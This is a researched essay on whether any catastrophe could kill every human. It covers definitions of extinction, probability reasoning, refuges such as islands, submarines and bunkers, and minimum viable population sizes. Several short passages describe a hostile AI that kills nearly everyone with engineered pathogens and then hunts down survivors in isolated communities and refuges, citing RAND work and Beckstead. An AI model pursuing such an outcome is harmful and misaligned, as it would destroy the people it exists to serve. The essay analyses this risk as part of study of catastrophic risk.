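# Could any catastrophe kill every human? The last survivors and the ranking of extinction risks

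## What counts as extinction, and why the last survivors matter

Human extinction means that no living humans remain. A disaster could kill almost everyone and still fall far short of that. About 8.2 billion people are alive today, so a disaster that killed 99% of them would leave 82 million, close to the population of Germany, and one that killed 99.99% would leave about 820,000. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the US research organisation RAND Corporation, does the same calculation for an imagined pathogen in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), and he reckons that even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. Whether a hazard could cause extinction therefore depends on what happens to the small fraction of people who outlive nearly everyone else.

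Natural hazards, such as asteroid impacts and giant eruptions, appear very unlikely to end the species in any one century. Geologists and astronomers have some record of how often they happen, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, adds that humans have already survived hundreds of thousands of years of them. Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced AI have no comparable record, so estimates of their risk depend heavily on judgement. Most of these hazards look capable of causing a global catastrophe, meaning a disaster that kills a large share of humanity, but few come with a detailed explanation of how they alone could kill everyone. A combination of disasters, such as a pandemic among people already starving after a war, might kill more people, but even then extinction would be very hard to cause.

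### Extinction, collapse and existential catastrophe

Public debate often confuses extinction, civilisational collapse and existential catastrophe. In a civilisational collapse, government and industrial supplies of food, water and power fail worldwide, but some people survive. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential.

That last idea goes back to Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, who sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal, and Bostrom included outcomes that leave people alive but permanently cripple their prospects. He excluded a world war fought with conventional weapons because humanity could eventually recover. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*,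 names three forms of existential catastrophe: a world without humans, a world that has lost civilisation and cannot regain it, and a world whose civilisation survives in a terrible form it cannot escape.

*Global Existential Risks* (The Honest Broker, 2024) reports that the US Congress used a narrower definition in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which limits "existential risk" to outcomes that would result in human extinction. Ord's definition also includes a permanent worldwide tyranny. The chance of existential catastrophe under his definition is therefore at least as high as the chance of extinction, and may be a good deal higher.

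Researchers define extinction differently. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use the strict biological definition, under which extinction has not happened if even one member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. Vermeer's team at RAND also counted only a complete wipeout, whereas in one large forecasting tournament extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), include disasters whose survivors never recover and die out much later. Bostrom defines "humanity" as intelligent life that originated on Earth, so descendants too different to interbreed with present-day humans would still count as survival.

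Suppose a disaster leaves only 3,000 people alive, all on one island. This counts as extinction under the tournament's definition but not under RAND's. For Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, it depends on what happens to the islanders' descendants.

Sienicki and Sienicki write about AI, but their main argument holds for any hazard. Evidence that something could wreck governments, power grids and supply chains does not show that it could kill everyone, because people live far apart, depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, and adapt. Anyone who claims that a hazard could cause extinction therefore needs to explain separately how the ruin of civilisation would lead to the death of the last person. The paper describes one such route as a series of steps: a hazardous process has serious effects, the effects spread, attempts to stop them fail, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and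 then survival or recovery fails too. Each step needs its own evidence, and strong evidence for the early steps does not support the last one. The order can vary, and a hazard might kill everyone without civilisation collapsing first. The argument is conceptual and includes no probability estimates, so it doesn't show how often the last step would happen, but it makes it easy to see when an author has skipped that step.

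Collapse could still make extinction more likely. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that humans living in stone-age conditions might or might not be more resilient than other animal species. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a scenario in which humanity never rebuilds after a nuclear war, and a later disaster that an advanced civilisation could easily have avoided kills the survivors. This decline might take hundreds or thousands of years. They leave open how likely it is.

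### Parfit's comparison

The best-known argument for caring so much about the last survivors comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In a 1984 passage that Bostrom quotes, Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He believed most people would see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

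Parfit was counting what comes after the war as well as the deaths. At today's population, the war that kills 99% kills about 8.1 billion people, and killing the rest adds 82 million. But those 82 million survivors could carry on civilisation, which is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people were alive at any time for a billion years, there would be at least 10 million billion lives of ordinary length. Eight billion deaths are a tiny fraction of that total.

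Some people therefore adopt an extinction-only ranking, which orders hazards by their chance of causing extinction and gives lesser disasters no weight. Parfit's reasoning supports a slightly wider ranking, because a permanent collapse would destroy much of the future that extinction would destroy.

The calculation also assumes that it is a loss if future people never exist, which many philosophers deny. According to the procreation asymmetry, creating a miserable person is bad, but creating a happy one is not in itself good. The review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that defenders of this view could think a peaceful extinction good and a permanent dystopia very bad. For them, a ranking that considers only extinction puts the wrong risks at the top.

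The public mostly disagrees with Parfit too, at least when first asked. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked British adults to make a similar comparison, with 80% killed instead of 99%. Of the 213 people who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order in the basic version, only 50 (23%) thought the step from 80% to 100% was the greater one. Using 80% should if anything have made people more likely to agree with Parfit, because the last step then kills a fifth of humanity instead of a hundredth. The share rose to 50% when the text reminded people that survivors could go on to a long future. It reached 77% when the text also promised that this future would be better than today in every way, though that promise supplies much of the argument for Parfit's view.

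People who think extinction would be bad do not necessarily make preventing it their top priority. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 251 Americans to rank eight public priorities. Reducing the risk of extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study catastrophic risk separately from the ethics of extinction, because defining risk by lost value ties the field to one group's values. An extinction-only ranking can meet that demand if readers treat it only as a ranking by probability. Whether anyone would be left alive is a factual question, and people can ask it without agreeing with Parfit.

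### Two probabilities

The ranking rests on a short formula:

*chance of extinction from a hazard = chance of the catastrophe × chance of extinction given the catastrophe*

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use three factors, *p* = *c* × *g* × *e*. Here *c* is the chance that a hazard gets past prevention and causes some catastrophe, *g* is the chance that the catastrophe then gets past the response and becomes global, and *e* is the chance that the global catastrophe kills everyone. Multiplying *c* by *g* gives the chance of the global catastrophe, which reduces the formula to the two factors above. Sienicki and Sienicki note that such a formula is only the multiplication rule of probability and does not require the factors to be independent. It leaves out extinction that happens without the catastrophe in question, such as through a slow fall in births, so an estimate of the total extinction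 risk has to add that separately.

Two imaginary hazards show how the order can change. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Imaginary hazard | Chance of catastrophe this century | Chance of extinction given the catastrophe | Chance of extinction this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| B | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2,000 |

Suppose hazard A has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and hazard B has a 1% chance, but B is fifty times as likely as A to cause extinction. If either catastrophe would kill two billion people on average, A accounts for 200 million expected deaths and B for 20 million. A health ministry would have good reason to prepare for A first, but someone who cared only about extinction would start with B.

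This order could easily change, because the chance of extinction given the catastrophe is usually the number with the least evidence behind it. Bostrom observes that when an analysis yields a tiny probability, the chance that the analysis is seriously flawed may easily be larger than the probability itself. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 1 in 20 chance that the experts on hazard A have overlooked some way it kills survivors, and that if they have, the chance of extinction given the catastrophe is really 1 in 5. That possibility alone adds 1 in 100 to the chance of extinction given the catastrophe, a hundred times the experts' own figure. The overall chance of extinction from A rises to about 1 in 1,000, which ranks A above B.

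### Four questions about a hazard

To estimate the chance that a catastrophe would cause extinction, we have to work out how it would kill the last survivors. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify extinction risks this way, and their classes, together with lethality, suggest four questions: does the hazard reach everyone, does it kill everyone it reaches, does it outlast stored supplies, and does it pursue those who escape? A hazard can cause extinction without meeting all four conditions. If it reaches everyone and kills them all at once, it doesn't need to last or pursue anyone, but if it leaves 820,000 people alive, it must either outlast their supplies or pursue them.

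A hazard that does not pursue people has two likely ways to reach everyone. It may be present everywhere people could live, as when a gamma-ray burst, a flash of intense radiation from space, strikes the whole planet. Or people may carry it with them, as they would a deadly infection with a long incubation period, though the infection would still have to get into disaster shelters, submarines and the settlements of isolated peoples. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider a third possibility, that a hazard reaches everyone by chance, too unlikely to matter.

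If a catastrophe exposed all 8.2 billion people, the expected number of survivors would fall below one only if their average chance of survival were less than 1 in 8.2 billion. Extinction is harder still when survivors are spread across separate groups. A refuge is any place or vessel whose occupants could outlast a catastrophe, whether or not anyone built it for that purpose. If 100 refuges each had a 90% chance of failing (an invented figure) and their fates were independent, the chance that all of them failed would be 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. If they all shared the same weakness, the chance could be as high as 90%. A plausible route to extinction therefore usually needs a common cause, meaning a single cause of death that strikes all the surviving groups.

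Some people have several years' worth of stored food, so a single lost harvest would not kill them. But dust from a large asteroid impact might stop people growing food for many years, and if the dust outlasted the stores, it could kill people the impact itself had not harmed. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this a habitat risk because it damages the environment that survivors depend on.

Pursuit means that an agent deliberately searches for survivors and kills them, adapting to their attempts to escape. Unlike dust or a virus, a human group or a machine intelligence might look for people in hiding, and it could also anticipate their plans and act against them in advance. Vermeer's team at RAND started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They came to think that an AI could probably kill nearly everyone with a combination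 of pathogens, but that it would still have to deal with the communities that cut themselves off, and keep doing so after human society had stopped supporting it.

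## Who would be out of reach: islands, submarines, polar stations and shelters

On any given day, thousands of people are in places that a global catastrophe would reach late or perhaps not at all. Most are there for work rather than to escape danger, and some belong to small societies that avoid outsiders. They could prevent extinction only if they held out long enough and could raise children afterwards.

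### Remote islands

Turchin and Green (2018), in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, estimate that the world has around a million islands, but they think only a few would make good refuges. Their ideal island is thousands of kilometres from any large settlement, has no airstrip and supports between 100 and 1,000 people who can feed themselves. It also has fresh water, timber, a harbour and high ground in case of tsunamis.

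Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean, comes close to being out of reach. It is 3,000 km from Réunion, and the return trip by ship takes 28 days. About 45 people live there, all at a scientific station. The main island has water and food but no large trees, so survivors might never be able to build a boat and leave. Pitcairn, in the Pacific, has a similar number of residents. A small community has lasted there for 200 years, though an earlier population died out.

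Islands are most vulnerable to what arrives by sea or air. A ship with an infected crew could wander for months before landing, and migratory birds can carry influenza. Turchin and Green think islands would work best as refuges in long but fairly weak catastrophes, and they expect submarines and bunkers to do better in short, violent ones.

Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, looked for a country that could keep a technological society running while a pandemic destroyed other societies. They compared 20 island states, each with more than 250,000 people and no land border, in nine areas covering location, population, resources and society. Australia ranked first, with New Zealand close behind and Iceland third. The others, including Japan and Malta, scored much lower. The University of Otago, where Wilson works, attributed Australia's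 ranking to its huge surplus of food and energy.

*Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (2021), a follow-up by the same researchers, combines 14 indices into a score between 0 and 1. Australia scored 0.71, New Zealand 0.64 and Iceland 0.58. For a nuclear winter, their paper *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight‐reducing catastrophes* adds the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu to those three.

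Boyd and Wilson did not settle how fast each country could close its borders, which may matter more than any factor they scored. If even one of their top candidates succeeded as a refuge, humanity would be far from extinction, since Australia alone has more than 25 million people. Places like Kerguelen would matter only if every large refuge failed.

### Submarines at sea

A nuclear-powered submarine makes its own oxygen and fresh water, and its crew can stay submerged for about three months. Turchin and Green (2017), in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, counted 130 to 150 of these submarines in the world's navies. Navies keep patrols secret, so Turchin and Green could only guess that 35 to 70 are at sea at once, carrying 3,500 to 7,000 people at roughly 100 each. Elsewhere in the paper they assume ten submarines and 1,000 people, so the true number could be much lower.

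A submarine crew would run out of food before other supplies. An Ohio-class submarine, the largest type in the US Navy, carries 155 people and 24 missiles weighing 59 tons each. Turchin and Green calculate that if the navy replaced the missiles with supplies, at 5 kg per person per day, the crew could last five years. They think the vessel could also go about that long without a dockyard. On an ordinary patrol, the crew would have to surface within months and return to land, where they would be exposed to any deadly infection still circulating.

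Most submariners are young enough to have children, but very few are women. The US Navy opened its submarines to women in 2010, and by 2016 it had selected 50 for the Ohio class. Since each vessel has two crews that take turns at sea, a typical patrol would have included only a handful. Turchin and Green suggest mixed crews, seeds, tools and textbooks as a cheap improvement. Even so, they roughly estimate that submarines would have a 1% to 10% chance of saving humanity, depending on the disaster.

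### Antarctic stations in winter

About 1,000 people spend the winter at research stations in Antarctica. The few dozen at the American station at the South Pole normally see no aircraft from about mid-February until late October, so an infection that appeared elsewhere in April could not reach them for half a year.

Polar stations depend completely on the food and fuel that ships and aircraft bring in the summer, and nobody can farm on the ice. If no ship came the next summer, the crews would have to leave or live on their remaining stocks. Each crew is also a small group of working adults, usually with more men than women, so several stations would probably have to combine to form a population that could last.

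### Peoples who avoid contact

*How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) cites an estimate by the advocacy group Survival International that there are more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples. The word "uncontacted" is disputed, since outsiders have met most of these peoples at least once. One of them, on North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean, probably has fewer than 100 members and attacks anyone who approaches. It appears to have survived the 2004 tsunami unharmed.

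These are whole communities with children, and they live without electricity, trade or modern medicine, so many of them might be little affected if the rest of the world vanished. They have little resistance to infections that are common elsewhere, so a pathogen that reached them would probably do more damage than it would in a city. Beckstead thinks it would take a special effort to infect them all, although animals could conceivably spread a pathogen that far. A worldwide failure of plant growth would also hit them hard, because they have no large food stores.

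### Government and private bunkers

Switzerland has bunker space for its entire population. The sources Beckstead cites list 300,000 communal bunkers with four and a half months of food. Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, among others, keep bunkers for their leaders, but secrecy makes it hard to know how long the occupants could last. Private firms also sell places in shelters. One American company, Radius Engineering, had built 1,100 shelters by 2010 and advertised models that could support people for six months to five years. Beckstead estimates that shelters generally hold no more than about a year of food.

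Bunkers protect people well against fallout, but an enemy can target one if it knows the location, and people might not have time to get inside before missiles hit. In a pandemic, someone without symptoms could bring the infection in. Government bunkers may also shelter the wrong people for repopulation. Senior officials are often past the age of having children, and the US government originally designed Mount Weather, one of its main bunkers, for men only. Vivos, a private company, planned to store frozen sperm and eggs.

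### Isolation in 1918 and during COVID-19

American Samoa and New Caledonia kept out the 1918 influenza pandemic and recorded no deaths from it, which Turchin and Green credit to strict quarantine. In neighbouring Western Samoa, where the authorities let an infected ship land, roughly a fifth of the population died. Both Samoas were remote, so distance alone does not explain the difference.

COVID-19 travelled faster. By November 2020, less than a year after the outbreak began, only nine countries still reported no cases (Huish, 2021, *Neither luck nor gift*). Two of them, Tonga and Kiribati, had outbreaks in early 2022. The virus also reached Antarctica, where it infected 36 people at a Chilean base in December 2020. A year later, about two-thirds of the 25 staff at a Belgian station caught it despite vaccination and quarantine. Both outbreaks came in the southern summer, when people were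 arriving, so they are weak evidence about the risk to stations already cut off by winter.

Baum and Adams (2022), in *Pandemic Refuges*, compared how places had fared against COVID-19 by 18 January 2022. Western Australia had 49 official cases per 100,000 people and New Zealand had 307. Iceland, third in Boyd and Wilson's ranking of refuges, had 13,724, compared with 19,553 in the United States. Iceland's death rate was about a twentieth of the American rate, but a far deadlier virus that spread as widely would have ruined the island as a refuge.

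Neither Western Australia nor China is an island. China reported 9 cases per 100,000 people, and a separate model estimated 1,358, which is still very low. China borders 14 countries by land, and the virus got in repeatedly. After two people brought it across the border from Myanmar, officials tested more than 280,000 residents. Baum and Adams conclude that a refuge can survive some exposure if it can stamp out each outbreak, and that being an island may not matter much.

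Western Australia relaxed its border rules in March 2022, and China dropped its zero-COVID policy that December, after which the virus spread through most of the country's population within weeks. Governments would presumably try harder against a disease that killed half of those it infected. But an infection that spread unnoticed for months could reach every country before anyone thought of closing a border.

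### The case for purpose-built refuges

None of these places was meant to restart humanity, so some researchers have proposed building one that is. The economist Robin Hanson starts from how much people differ in their ability to survive a disaster. If everyone were equally vulnerable, he argues, a disaster would leave either a large population or nobody, and a refuge would almost never make the difference. But location, health and stored supplies vary a great deal, so a disaster might leave just a few people alive. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, models this with a short equation:

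1/*D* = 1/*S* + 1/*T*

Here *T* is the population before the disaster, *D* is the number of deaths, and *S* is the strength of the disaster, measured by the deaths it would cause in an unlimited population. The last survivors are by far the hardest to kill. When *S* equals the whole population, half the people die. Killing 99% takes an *S* of 99 times the population, and leaving only 100 people out of 8.2 billion takes about 82 million times the population.

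Hanson set the curve to match the record of deaths in war, and assumed that humanity would die out if fewer than 100 people survived near one another. His model gives a 1 in 500,000 chance each year of a disaster that leaves fewer than 100 people, and less than a 1 in 3 million chance of one that kills everybody. Most disasters that leave fewer than 100 people would therefore have some survivors, and a refuge might prevent extinction. If everyone were equally vulnerable, the yearly chance of extinction would be about 1 in 1,000. No war has come close to killing that many people, so these numbers illustrate how much differences in vulnerability matter, but are poor estimates of the actual risk.

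He imagines real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers living in secret rooms deep in a mine. He expects the survivors to need hunting skills more than machines, because a hundred people could not run a factory, and perhaps not even a farming society.

The philosopher Karim Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks: Exploring a Robust Risk Reduction Strategy*, gives a more detailed design. His shelter would house about 150 people aged 18 to 40, with equal numbers of men and women, and a store of frozen embryos. It would always be occupied, so that nobody could bring in an infection by entering at the last minute. Each group would serve for about a year, after several weeks in quarantine. A small nuclear reactor would power indoor farms, and the occupants would have provisions for at least a few decades. Jebari compares the cost with the $2 billion price of an Ohio-class submarine. Even at ten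 times that price, the shelter would cost far less than the $700 billion he estimates for a Moon colony of 80 people.

### Beckstead's objection

Beckstead doubts that such shelters would add much. For a refuge to matter, a catastrophe must happen, the people inside must survive it, and they must be able to help humanity recover when nobody outside could. He reviewed the catastrophes other researchers had proposed and found very few that met the last two conditions.

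Some catastrophes would destroy the refuge along with everything else. He puts hostile AI in this group, since an adversary that searches for survivors could probably find them. Others would leave so many people alive that the refuge would hardly matter. Lasting damage to the environment would still be there when the occupants came out. He found only two scenarios, both of which he considers doubtful, in which the occupants might be the only survivors of the destruction itself: a pandemic engineered to kill everyone, and cobalt bombs, which are nuclear weapons designed to spread long-lived radiation.

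His argument is harder to make for famine and social collapse. A refuge would hold only a tiny part of the world's remaining food, but if it were secret and well organised, its occupants might keep their share while people outside fought over the rest. Beckstead accepts this but adds that a group of armed survivors holding a grain store could do the same.

Turchin and Green reply that Beckstead underestimates engineered pandemics and radioactive contamination. They also make a quick calculation for asteroids, which assumes that submarines help only when the object is about 10 km across. Such objects account for roughly 3% of large impacts, smaller ones for 97%, and ones too large for anyone to survive for 0.1%. On those figures, an impact is about 30 times as likely to be one where a refuge helps as one that nobody could survive. However, they concede that in the most plausible catastrophes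 more people would survive on land than in submarines, which is close to Beckstead's point.

His argument is about whether to spend money on new refuges, but it also bears on the chance of extinction. If extra shelters would add little because so many people are already out of reach, then a hazard that doesn't seek out survivors is very unlikely to kill everyone.

### New shelters against biological threats

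Recent projects have mostly concerned biological threats, especially mirror bacteria. These are hypothetical bacteria made of mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. Because they could spread through soil, water and air, a remote location might offer no protection.

Horn (2024), in *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as USD10 000*, proposes an inflatable plastic room set up inside a garage or warehouse. A fan draws air through several filters in a row and keeps the pressure higher inside than outside, so that air flows out through any small hole. Horn estimates that materials for six people would cost $46,400, or about $7,700 per person, excluding labour. Two philanthropic funds have paid for some of the work, and he has started a company to sell the shelters.

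By Horn's estimate, the filters could let through no more than one bacterium in 10^14. He assumes that each cubic metre of air holds 10 million bacteria, about the highest level on record from dust storms, so a year's air for four people would contain up to a trillion (10^12). He also assumes that a single bacterium could kill everybody inside, and he wants the chance of that to be no more than 1%. When researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear laboratory, tested filters in series, about one particle in 10^12 got through on average, and one in 10^10 in the worst case. At those rates, between one and 100 bacteria would get in each year. Horn expects to close the gap, but nobody has yet shown that this is possible at the scale of a home.

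Readers of *Last line of defense*, Horn's post about the shelter on the LessWrong forum, raised practical problems. Air could leak around the edge of a filter, or a battery could fail and let the pressure drop. One reader argued that mirror bacteria might do the most harm to the food supply, which a tent would not protect. Horn answered that backup systems and tear-resistant materials would deal with many of the faults, but he agreed that food and water were not fully solved.

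Larger funders are backing simpler equipment for many more people. In *The four pillars*, Snyder-Beattie (2025) recommends protective equipment, buildings with physical barriers and sterilisation, early detection and rapid medical treatments. Any pathogen must enter the body to do harm, so Snyder-Beattie expects barriers to work even against a new one. They would keep essential workers alive and industry running while scientists looked for a cure.

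He is a managing director at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, which expects to give more than $100 million to biosecurity in 2026. Its *Request for Proposals* (2026) asks for cheap air filters, disinfectant vapours and stockpiles of respirators, but does not list sealed refuges among its priorities. If the equipment works, it could save millions of people in ordinary buildings, compared with the few thousand that Horn's shelters might save.

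### How the refuges compare

These refuges have different weaknesses. An infection might reach people in a bunker but not those in a submarine. Years of darkness would starve a submarine's crew, but some islanders might still have fish to eat. Nobody has tested how well a refuge would protect people who were being hunted, so the last column of the table shows only how easy the occupants would be to find.

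| Refuge | Does the hazard reach it? | Does it kill the occupants? | Does it outlast their supplies? | Could a pursuer find them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote islands | Infection needs a ship, aircraft or bird; dust and cold arrive anyway | Little protection once it arrives | Some could last indefinitely if farming or fishing continues | Easily |
| Submarines at sea | Infection cannot reach a healthy crew that stays submerged | Good protection from blast and radiation | After about three months; perhaps five years with a refit | With difficulty, until they surface |
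| Antarctic stations in winter | Infection has to wait for the first summer arrivals | Little protection once it arrives | Probably within a year or two without deliveries | Easily |
| Peoples who avoid contact | Infection needs an intruder or an animal carrier | Very vulnerable to disease | Not while the land and sea still feed them | Probably, from the air |
| Bunkers | Infection may enter with the occupants | Good protection from fallout, much less from a direct hit | After months or, in a few cases, years | Easily, unless the site is secret |
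| Horn's filtered shelter | Only if the filters or the air pressure fail | Perhaps everyone, after a single leak | Depends on stored food, clean water and power | Easily |

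## How few people could repopulate the Earth

People who outlasted a catastrophe in a refuge would still have to found a lasting population, and small populations face three threats. Relatives have children together, which brings out the effects of harmful genes. Bad luck, such as a generation with very few daughters, can wipe out a small group but would hardly affect a large one. A small group may also lack the skills or workers to feed itself.

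Biologists define a minimum viable population as the smallest population with a given chance of surviving for a given time. A group with a 90% chance of lasting a century can be much smaller than one with a 99% chance of lasting a thousand years, so there is no single minimum for humans.

### Inbreeding

Most people carry a few harmful genes that do no damage because the copy from the other parent works normally. A child of two relatives may inherit the same harmful copy from both parents. The inbreeding coefficient, *F*, is the chance that a person's two copies of a gene descend from the same copy in a shared ancestor. *F* is 6.25% for a child of first cousins and 25% for a child of a brother and sister.

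In a closed population where people pair up at random, *F* rises with every generation:

*F* = 1 − (1 − 1/(2*Ne*))^*t*

Here *t* is the number of generations, and *Ne* is the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised breeding population that would lose genetic diversity as fast as the real one. *Ne* is usually well below the head count because some people have no children and others have many.

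With an effective size of 50, 1/(2*Ne*) is 0.01, so after ten generations, or roughly 250 years, the inbreeding coefficient *F* is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. An average couple would then be more closely related than first cousins. With an effective size of 500, *F* after the same time is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%.

The amount of harm this would do is less certain. Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook (2014), in *Genetics in conservation management*, estimate that five generations at an effective population size of 50 reduce the fitness of wild animals (their survival and reproduction combined) by 26% on average. They assume that the harmful genes each animal carries are together equivalent to 12 genes that would each kill an animal that inherited two copies. Estimates for modern humans range from 0.58 to 3.2, but these probably understate the harm because they count only deaths, not lost fertility.

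Inbreeding can also remove some of the worst genes, since individuals with two copies die before they reproduce. Some biologists attribute the survival of island foxes to this process, as the foxes have lasted for thousands of generations with very little genetic diversity. *Inbreeding Depression in Wild Mammals* notes that others doubt the foxes escaped harm, because they have few young and catch diseases easily.

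### The 50/500 rule

In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed two thresholds that conservationists still use. An effective population size of 50 should prevent serious inbreeding in the short term, and 500 should preserve a species' ability to adapt indefinitely. Franklin based the first figure mostly on the experience of animal breeders and calculated the second as the size at which new mutations would replace genetic variation as fast as chance removed it.

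These are effective sizes, and a typical population has five to ten members for each effective one. At that ratio, a human population would need 250 to 500 people to avoid inbreeding problems and 2,500 to 5,000 to keep its ability to adapt, according to an article in The Conversation.

Frankham and colleagues think both thresholds should double, to 100 and 1,000. They treated a 10% loss of fitness over five generations as the acceptable limit. In theory, staying within that limit requires an effective size of 142, but they settled on "at least 100" because the data were limited and natural selection might remove some of the harmful genes. By the same conversion, humanity would need 500 to 1,000 people in the short term and 5,000 to 10,000 in the long term. Franklin and two co-authors defended the original numbers, and Frankham's team answered them in *50/500 rules need upward revision to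 100/1000* (2014).

The dispute matters less for human extinction than for conservation, because both sides set their thresholds to keep animals healthy. A human population could fall below either threshold and survive in poorer health.

### Chance and the birth rate

If a group has only ten births in a generation, there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that all ten are boys. With 100 births the chance is negligible. A run of accidents, illness or infertility is also more dangerous to a small group, which can die out even if its members are genetically healthy.

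Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, used simulations to test whether Neanderthals could have died out simply because there were so few of them. They used birth and death rates from recent hunter-gatherers and inbreeding estimates from modern humans, and ran ten 10,000-year simulations for each starting population size. Inbreeding and chance together caused extinctions only when the population started with 50 people.

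The birth rate mattered much more. In the basic model, women gave birth every three years and the population grew by about 0.8% a year. The researchers then assumed that people in small populations have trouble finding partners and help with childcare, so fewer women have babies at any one time. When this effect lengthened the gap between births to four years, all ten runs with 1,000 people ended in extinction. At 3.6 years, at least one run did. Both gaps are within the range of averages for real hunter-gatherers, which is 2.3 to 5.4 years.

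Nobody has measured how strongly small population size reduces human births, so the simulations cannot show how likely such a decline would be. They also use the child death rates of hunter-gatherers. Modern survivors who still knew about germs and clean water might prevent many of those deaths, and their population could then survive with longer gaps between births.

Some biologists try to cover all the biological threats with one number, the minimum viable population. In *Minimum viable population size*, Traill, Bradshaw and Brook (2007) collected estimates for 212 species and adjusted them to a common standard, a 99% chance of lasting 40 generations, which for humans would be about 1,000 years. The median was 4,169 individuals. An earlier study by Brook, Traill and Bradshaw (2006) found a median of 1,377 across 1,198 species, but for only a 90% chance of lasting 100 years.

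The figure of 4,169 is not a reliable estimate for humans. Traill and colleagues found that body weight, generation length and number of young barely predicted how large a population a species needed. Humans can also store grain, treat wounds and arrange marriages between distant groups, and no wild animal can do all three.

### Skills and working hands

More than 100 men on John Franklin's Arctic expedition in the 1840s died in a region where the Inuit had lived for generations. They were fit and well supplied, but they could not hunt as the Inuit did. Luisa Rodriguez discusses the case in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020), and thinks survivors of a collapse today would do better. Between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and the others would have books, knives, matches and leftover food while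 they learned. A popular survival handbook she checked contained nearly all the techniques that would have saved the explorers in her examples.

Skills can also disappear over several generations. Luisa Rodriguez gives the example of archery in the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021). Most pupils end up worse than their teacher, so a group needs enough pupils for at least one to become as good. Some Polynesian islanders forgot how to build boats, and one group of Tasmanians apparently forgot how to make fire. Even so, Tasmania's people survived for about 10,000 years cut off from the Australian mainland before the British arrived.

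### Why estimates for a space colony differ so much

Several researchers have calculated how many people it would take to found a colony in space. Their answers range from about 100 to more than 40,000, mainly because they set different goals.

*Computing the minimal crew* (Marin and Beluffi, 2018) gives one of the lowest estimates, based on a simulated 6,300-year voyage to a planet orbiting the nearest star. The ship's rules forbid relatives to have children together, limit childbearing to women between the ages of 32 and 40, and stop births whenever the ship is 90% full. Marin and Beluffi ran the simulation 100 times for each crew size. With 50 people, about half the voyages succeeded, and with 98, all of them did. In a sample of ten voyages that started with 60 people, the three failures all came in the first thousand years. A disaster in year 2,500 that killed 30% of the people on board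 never ended a voyage, because by then the population had grown to several hundred.

Marin and Beluffi describe 98 as a lower limit, since their program leaves out mutation, natural selection and the random loss of genes. The program also starts with young, unrelated people in equal numbers of men and women. A disaster could leave a much less balanced group, such as a submarine crew with hardly any women.

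Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, estimated that a Mars colony would need at least 110 people. He based this on working time, not genetics, comparing the hours of work the colony would need with the hours its members could supply. After sleep, meals and rest, and allowing for people too young or old to work, he estimated that 31.25% of the colony's total time would be available for work. One person could not make air, grow food, smelt metal and build shelters in that time. In a larger group, people share buildings and machines, so each person has less to do, and at 110 people the work fits into the time available. He calls this a rough estimate. Survivors on Earth would not have to make air, but they might lack the modern tools he assumes.

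The anthropologist Cameron Smith set a higher standard in *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (2014). He wanted the travellers to stay in good health for five generations, about 150 years, even if a severe catastrophe struck. He calculated that this would take 14,000 to 44,000 people and recommended 40,000. According to *Want to Colonize an Alien Planet?*, he advised planners to leave a good margin for disaster instead of sending the fewest people who might survive.

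Even 14,000 people can die out if they have too few children. When Marin and Beluffi simulated a spaceship crew of that size and limited women to an average of two children each, the crew died out within about 1,300 years. Some people are infertile and others die young, so two children per woman were not enough to replace the dead.

### Real founder groups

In 1790 nine mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* settled on Pitcairn with about 18 Polynesians. Within ten years, murder and illness had killed all but one of the men. Yet by 1856 the community had more than 190 members and had outgrown the island. Most residents of Tristan da Cunha, in the South Atlantic, descend from about 15 early settlers. That community survived the drowning of 15 of its men in an accident in 1885 and has about 240 members today. They have an unusually high rate of asthma.

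So a few dozen people can found a community that lasts two centuries. But passing ships brought both islands goods and new residents, which would not happen after a global catastrophe. These two communities are also ones that survived, unlike Pitcairn's earlier inhabitants.

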